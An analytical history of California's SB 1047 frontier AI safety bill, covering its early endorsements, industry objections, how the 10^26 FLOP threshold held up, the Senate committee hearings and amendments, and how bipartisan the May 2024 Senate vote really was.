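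The release also described Congress as "paralyzed" and the future of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as "in doubt". Wiener said his bill drew heavily on that order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. He wanted to put similar precautions into a statute, which a new president could not cancel. President Trump did revoke the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

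California was a natural place for the bill because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the state had already passed its own data privacy and net neutrality laws when Congress failed to. Wiener told Albergotti that he was protecting Californians, not acting as a substitute federal regulator, though he hoped other states and eventually Congress would follow. He also argued that safety was good for business, since people would not adopt a technology they did not trust.

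### The early endorsements

The best-known endorsements in the release came from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton said forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He called the bill's approach "very sensible" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio called the bill practical and "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators", which suggests he would have gone further.

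Both men are authorities on how AI systems work and how quickly they have improved, so their alarm deserves weight. But neither discussed a particular clause, and they aren't experts on whether a developer could comply with the shutdown duty or how a court would read the definition of a covered model. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, was more specific. He supported the bill for its cybersecurity rules because he worried about adversaries stealing a powerful system from a leading lab.

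Wiener also found unexpected support, or at least tolerance, for the bill. He told Albergotti that he had spent nearly a year meeting people and had changed the bill several times before introducing it, partly in response to people who leaned towards "accelerationism", the view that AI development should go as fast as possible. He had discussed the bill with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not say what they thought of it. He had expected people to yell at him, but two weeks after the announcement, more people seemed to be angry about his other bill, which would have limited the speed of new cars.

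### The objection that Washington should do it

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, came out against the bill on 20 February. Its paper, *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, argued that Wiener was wrong to think federal action unlikely, because the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute and the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was asking industry and academics how to write safety standards. The paper said that a California law would duplicate that work and encourage other states to write conflicting rules, and that companies might leave. ITIF wanted national standards that barred states from setting their own.

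Wiener agreed with part of this. He told KQED that he would "love to have one unified, federal law", but that Congress had not come close to passing one. Three days after ITIF's article, he told Albergotti that an executive order "has its limits" and that without a statute nobody could be sure the standards were binding. This is the better argument, because ITIF had shown that federal officials were working on the issue, not that they could compel a company to do anything. Wiener had also tied the bill to federal work by requiring developers to follow guidance that included NIST's.

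The worry about conflicting state laws was more serious, and people outside industry shared it. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies digital forensics, told KQED that he didn't think it made sense for individual states to regulate AI, but that if any state did, it should be California, because that would put pressure on Washington. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports also disliked a patchwork of state laws, but thought Congress might take 10 or 20 years to act. Almost three years later, Washington was still relying on a voluntary approach, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom is a political opponent of the president, but events so far have supported Wiener on this point.

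ITIF's complaints about the drafting are harder to answer. It objected that developers would have to predict a model's abilities before training it, when even experts struggled to describe what existing models could do, and that a wrong prediction could make them felons. This overstates the danger, because a developer that could not make the prediction was free not to certify, and perjury normally requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false. But a developer that did not certify faced what ITIF called a "formidable nine-step regulatory regime", and one step was to follow all covered guidance. This included practices that experts in universities or nonprofits "commonly or generally recognized", and such experts often disagree. Wiener gave developers no way to choose between conflicting advice.

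### How the 10^26 threshold held up

At first, Wiener's training-compute threshold worked as he intended. It was easy to measure, companies could tell in advance whether a model would cross it, and his office said no existing model had. The case for it rested on the assumption that the most dangerous models would also take the most computation to train.

That assumption soon weakened. In March 2025 the software developer Willison (2025) posted a statement from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had also used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. Citing a clarification on X, backslashN (2026) wrote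 in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the first. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models could have used more, since Kaplan had said only "most". The computing test would probably still have caught some of the strongest models in 2026, but it would have missed many that were stronger than any that existed when Wiener chose it.

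The performance test might have covered models trained with less computation. The introduced definition referred to training with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and then to models of similar performance. The date is most naturally read as setting a fixed yardstick, so that a later model counted if it did as well as one that 10^26 operations could have produced in 2024. Developers have since learned to get much more out of each operation. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a company in 2026 could match the 2024 yardstick with a ninth of the computation, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and its model would still be covered. A Claude model at the frontier in 2026 would easily meet that standard. A judge would be unlikely to exempt a much better model on the grounds that its performance was not "similar", especially since Wiener had instructed courts to interpret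 the bill liberally.

By the April hearing, Wiener had agreed to delete the words "in 2024", which staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as language that drafters had meant to take out. Without those words, a developer could argue that its model should be compared with one trained on 10^26 FLOP today, a standard that gets harder to meet every year.

With a fixed yardstick, the bill would have covered small companies too once training became cheap enough for them to build models as good as the best of 2024, despite the assurance from Wiener's office that it created no new obligations for startups. Many could have avoided most of the duties by showing that their model was weaker than one with a positive safety determination. But that required the developer of a stronger model to have made such a determination, or a comparison with a harmless model that the bill didn't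 cover. ITIF found the clause on "similar general capability" largely unintelligible because Wiener had not defined the benchmarks or what counted as similar.

In SB 53, Wiener kept the computing threshold but left out the performance test, though computation used in later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Most of the Claude models that Kaplan described would therefore fall outside that law's definition. The law requires the Department to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition. In November 2026 a state report went further and recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California.

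## From the Senate committees to the vote of 21 May 2024

The Senate sent SB 1047 to two policy committees, Judiciary and Governmental Organization, and then to Appropriations. The first hearing was on 2 April, seven weeks before the floor vote. In that time only one senator voted against the bill. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists five amended texts between 20 March and 16 May.

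### What the Judiciary staff made of the bill

For the first hearing, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote a 38-page analysis of the 20 March text. They sympathised with the bill's aims but found many problems with its drafting.

A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) criticized the positive safety determination, a developer's certified finding that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. The coalition called the requirement a "perpetual catch-22", saying that a developer would have to train a model to test it but could not start training until it had made the determination. Staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which only told developers to "determine whether" they could make the finding. A developer that could not make it was free to train the model under safeguards, and staff expected most to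 be in that position.

Staff were right about the text, but their answer also explains why people misread it. Wiener had put the determination first and written the safeguards as a fallback, although in practice the safeguards would normally have applied.

Staff were more receptive to two other complaints. The coalition said nobody could tell which models the performance test covered. Staff agreed the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". They also called the wording on "covered guidance", the outside standards that developers had to follow, "arguably overly vague". Wiener had left it open on purpose because the field was still changing and nobody could yet list the right standards or the bodies that would write them. He promised to keep working on both problems. The coalition wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute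 finished its own standards.

Two sets of professional lobbyists opposing the bill had nearly opposite ideas of whom it covered, which unintentionally gave some support to staff's point about clarity. The coalition complained that the bill covered any fine-tuning by a developer's customers. Chamber of Progress, the technology industry group, complained that it gave special treatment to "derivative" models, those built on existing ones, and so protected the companies that owned the originals. Chamber of Progress was closer to the text, since the main duties fell on developers of original models.

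Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill made developers guard against imagined threats and "every conceivable harm". Staff cited the 2023 extinction statement in response and pointed out how severe a harm had to be before the bill applied. They added that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and protect the weights. Those promises weaken the claim that the threats were imaginary, but the companies had not agreed that a state could sue them if they failed to keep them.

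The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted it to be stricter. It called for state or independent audits, writing that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework." It also wanted to drop the $500 million minimum for damage from cyberattacks and autonomous crime, because a developer could hardly measure such a figure in early testing. Staff thought independent audits "may be critical" but left the decision to Wiener.

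### The hearing of 2 April

Thomas Umberg, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, called SB 1047 one of the most important bills of the year. He then gave each side the usual two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, then 19, and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spoke for the bill. Wiener had also brought the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to answer technical questions, but nobody asked him any.

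CalChamber's lobbyist objected that developers would be liable even when somebody else "jailbroke" a model, meaning bypassed its safeguards. That overstated the liability, because the bill required only reasonable safeguards. Chamber of Progress repeated that the rules would protect big companies from new competitors. Wiener answered that it was odd to hear this from a group whose members included Google, Meta and Amazon.

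That was a good line but a weak argument. A better answer is that a new company training a model above the threshold would have had the same duties as Google, while one training a smaller, weaker model would have had none. Chamber of Progress had a stronger point about the future, when cheaper computing would bring more newcomers above the threshold. Umberg called that a legitimate concern and asked for suggested wording. Wiener said he "fundamentally" disagreed and would not promise amendments based on it.

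Dave Min, a Democrat with a background in banking law who voted for the bill, asked the most searching questions. He doubted that California could pay for regulators good enough to understand AI. He thought companies might treat compliance as a formality, then tell Washington that California was already dealing with the issue. Wiener replied that the bill required no licence and no government approval before release, so the state would not supervise AI companies as it supervised banks. It would set rules for testing, and the Attorney General could sue anyone who broke them. This answered only part of Min's objection, since somebody in the Attorney General's office would still have to judge whether a laboratory's tests were good enough.

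Roger Niello, a Republican, doubted that one state could prevent the harms if the rest of the world did nothing. He said he could not support the bill as it stood but would not vote no, because other governments might follow California's example.

Umberg then went through his own concerns, mostly about legal drafting. Three weeks later Wiener told the next committee what he had changed. The table compares Umberg's points with Wiener's list, which comes from CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024).

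| Umberg's concern on 2 April | Wiener's answer by 23 April |
|---|---|
| The state could not have everything running by 1 January 2025 | Not on his list |
| "Covered guidance" was vague | He clarified the definition |
| The computing threshold would soon be out of date, so the Frontier Model Division might need power to change it | The Division could issue guidance on which models the bill covered |
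| "Reasonable cause", the test for the Attorney General to sue, had no definition | Not on his list |
| A company 1% at fault might have to pay all the damages | He deleted the clause on joint and several liability |
| The bill excused good-faith errors but not unreasonable determinations | He clarified how the two rules fit together |
| A state agency would draft jury instructions, normally the Judicial Council's job | He clarified the Council's authority |
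| The bill did not provide for punitive damages | He added them to what the Attorney General could seek |

Wiener told the second committee that existing law already provided for joint and several liability and would continue to apply. The change to the bill on this point therefore left the company in Umberg's 1% example as exposed to liability as before.

The committee voted 8–0 after Umberg had left the room, and it held the roll open for him. The official count was 9–0, with two members not voting.

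### The five amended texts

Wiener amended the bill himself on 20 March, before any hearing. The amended text still had the stray words "in 2024" in the performance test. Judiciary staff headed their analysis with the name "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act", but used "Models Act", the version that lasted, when they summarised the text.

The text of 8 April contained the changes the Judiciary Committee had asked for. It removed "in 2024", added co-authors and introduced a new definition of artificial intelligence. Dozens of AI bills were before the Legislature that spring, and committee staff wanted them all to use the same definition. Working with Wiener and others, they had combined wording from international bodies and the federal standards agency. The definition covered any "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that affect its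 surroundings. It made little difference to who had to comply with SB 1047, because that depended on the computing and performance tests.

The largest changes came on 16 April. The Senate's records list them as "author's amendments", the usual label when an author changes a bill without a committee vote, but Wiener said they had followed from his exchange with Umberg. They also replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". The official digests, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), show that both versions used the same standard, under which a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The new text made it optional for developers to decide whether they could meet that standard, which the earlier text had required of all of them.

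The new wording made the coalition's catch-22 reading much harder to defend, because the exemption was now clearly optional rather than a condition of training. Wiener did not give this as the reason for the change or credit the coalition with it.

Wiener amended the bill again on 30 April, and the last Senate version followed on 16 May, when the Appropriations Committee passed the bill "as amended". Both versions have the same digest as the 16 April version. The main duties were therefore settled by mid-April, and the later amendments changed details that the digest does not cover.

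### Governmental Organization and Appropriations

Few senators were in the room when the Governmental Organization Committee took up the bill on 23 April. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke about CalCompute, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice spoke about safety. Two trade groups, CalChamber and TechNet, opposed the bill. CalChamber's speaker, who was standing in for a colleague, repeated the complaints from the first hearing almost word for word, including an objection to "positive safety determinations", a term Wiener had removed from the bill a week earlier.

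One of Wiener's own examples worked against him by supporting the coalition's argument to Judiciary staff that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. He told the committee that in 2022 an AI model had generated tens of thousands of new toxins, as dangerous as the worst known nerve agents. By his own account, no model that existed in 2024 had reached the bill's threshold, so the 2022 model must have been well below it.

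The main surprise of the hearing was that Scott Wilk, the Republican vice chair, promised Wiener his vote. Wilk said he had abstained in the Judiciary Committee because the subject was over his head, but had since been reading about AI and now preferred to "err on the side of safety than innovation". The committee passed the bill 11–0, with five members not voting.

The Appropriations hearing on 6 May took almost no time. The committee had 99 measures on its agenda, and Wiener, like the other authors with costly bills, waived his presentation. According to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), only the lobbyist Chris Micheli spoke on SB 1047, supporting it for the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. The statewide chamber opposed it. Nobody estimated the bill's cost, and the Department of Finance had no file on any measure heard that day. The committee put the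 bill on its suspense file.

Ten days later the California Senate Appropriations Committee released the bill by 5 votes to 0, with two members not voting. The bill could have failed there, because the committee stopped others that afternoon, including a tax exemption for the families of dead service members, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024).

### The floor vote

CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024) records Wiener's short speech to the full Senate on 21 May. He went over the bill's aims and supporters, then promised critics among startups and developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, that he would keep taking their suggestions in the Assembly so that the bill affected only "the truly largest and most powerful models".

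No other senator asked to speak, and the Senate passed the bill 32–1. Three senators besides its author wanted to discuss the next bill, which concerned plastic grocery bags. The Senate dealt with 113 measures that day.

### How bipartisan the votes were

The Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting. A bill needs 21 ayes in the 40-member Senate, however few members vote no, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but gives the bill's author less offence. The single no vote may therefore understate opposition to the bill.

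Most of the senators who did not vote on SB 1047 were probably Republicans. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) gives only totals, but the hearings help identify them. In the Judiciary Committee, the two who did not vote appear to have been Wilk, who said he had abstained, and Niello, who had said he would not vote either way.

LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that five Democrats and two Republicans in Appropriations voted to put the bill on the suspense file, a procedural step that did not commit them to supporting it. When the committee later voted to pass the bill, two of the seven did not vote. They seem to have been present, because the committee passed Wiener's bill on car break-ins 7–0 the same day. The two Republicans are the most likely abstainers.

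The bill received 32 ayes and one no, with seven votes missing. Democrats held 32 seats, but one of them, Ben Allen, did not answer any of the roll calls that the floor transcript prints by name, and he was probably absent all day. If so, at least one Republican voted for the bill, most likely Wilk. The other seven Republicans would then account for the no and six of the missing votes, and Allen for the seventh. Other combinations are possible only if more Democrats also did not vote for the bill.

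It is therefore more accurate to say that the bill had Democratic support and very little open opposition in May than to call its Senate support "bipartisan". Among Republicans, Wilk promised his vote and Niello was polite, but all four legislators who put their names to the bill were Democrats, as LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows. Senator Scott Wiener's office used the word "bipartisan" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* about the final Senate vote in August, when nine senators voted no.

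Democrats voted for the bill partly to keep it moving. Umberg called it a work in progress, and Min voted aye while asking for a "strip down version". Senators were willing to divide over Wiener's other bills, and his proposal on car speeds passed by only 22–13 the same day.

The organised opposition was also narrow at this stage. In April, Judiciary staff listed nine opponents, all trade associations, and 41 supporters, including the three sponsors. The supporters were mostly AI safety groups, small technology companies and investors. Staff wrote of support from "labor organizations", but listed only one, a council of ironworkers. The startup Imbue backed the bill even though, according to Wiener, it would have to comply with it. No leading AI developer appears on either list under its own name. Umberg had received only two letters against the bill but "a bazillion phone calls". The startup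 and open-source critics whom Wiener addressed on 21 May had not sent a witness to any of the three Senate hearings.

### What the Assembly added later

The text that senators passed lacked several of the bill's best-known features. The Assembly's first amended text, on 5 June, changed the test for an exemption, requiring a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability. The 20 June text removed the exemption, created a Board of Frontier Models and required the Frontier Model Division to update the definition of a covered model every year, starting by 2027. Umberg had suggested something similar in April.

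The yearly outside audit that the Future of Life Institute had wanted entered the digest on 3 July, with a start date of 2028. The Assembly text of 19 August moved that date up to 2026 but removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false certificates. Developers would send their compliance statements to the Attorney General instead. The text also scaled back CalCompute. The state would no longer set out to build a cluster, and a consortium would write a plan for one.
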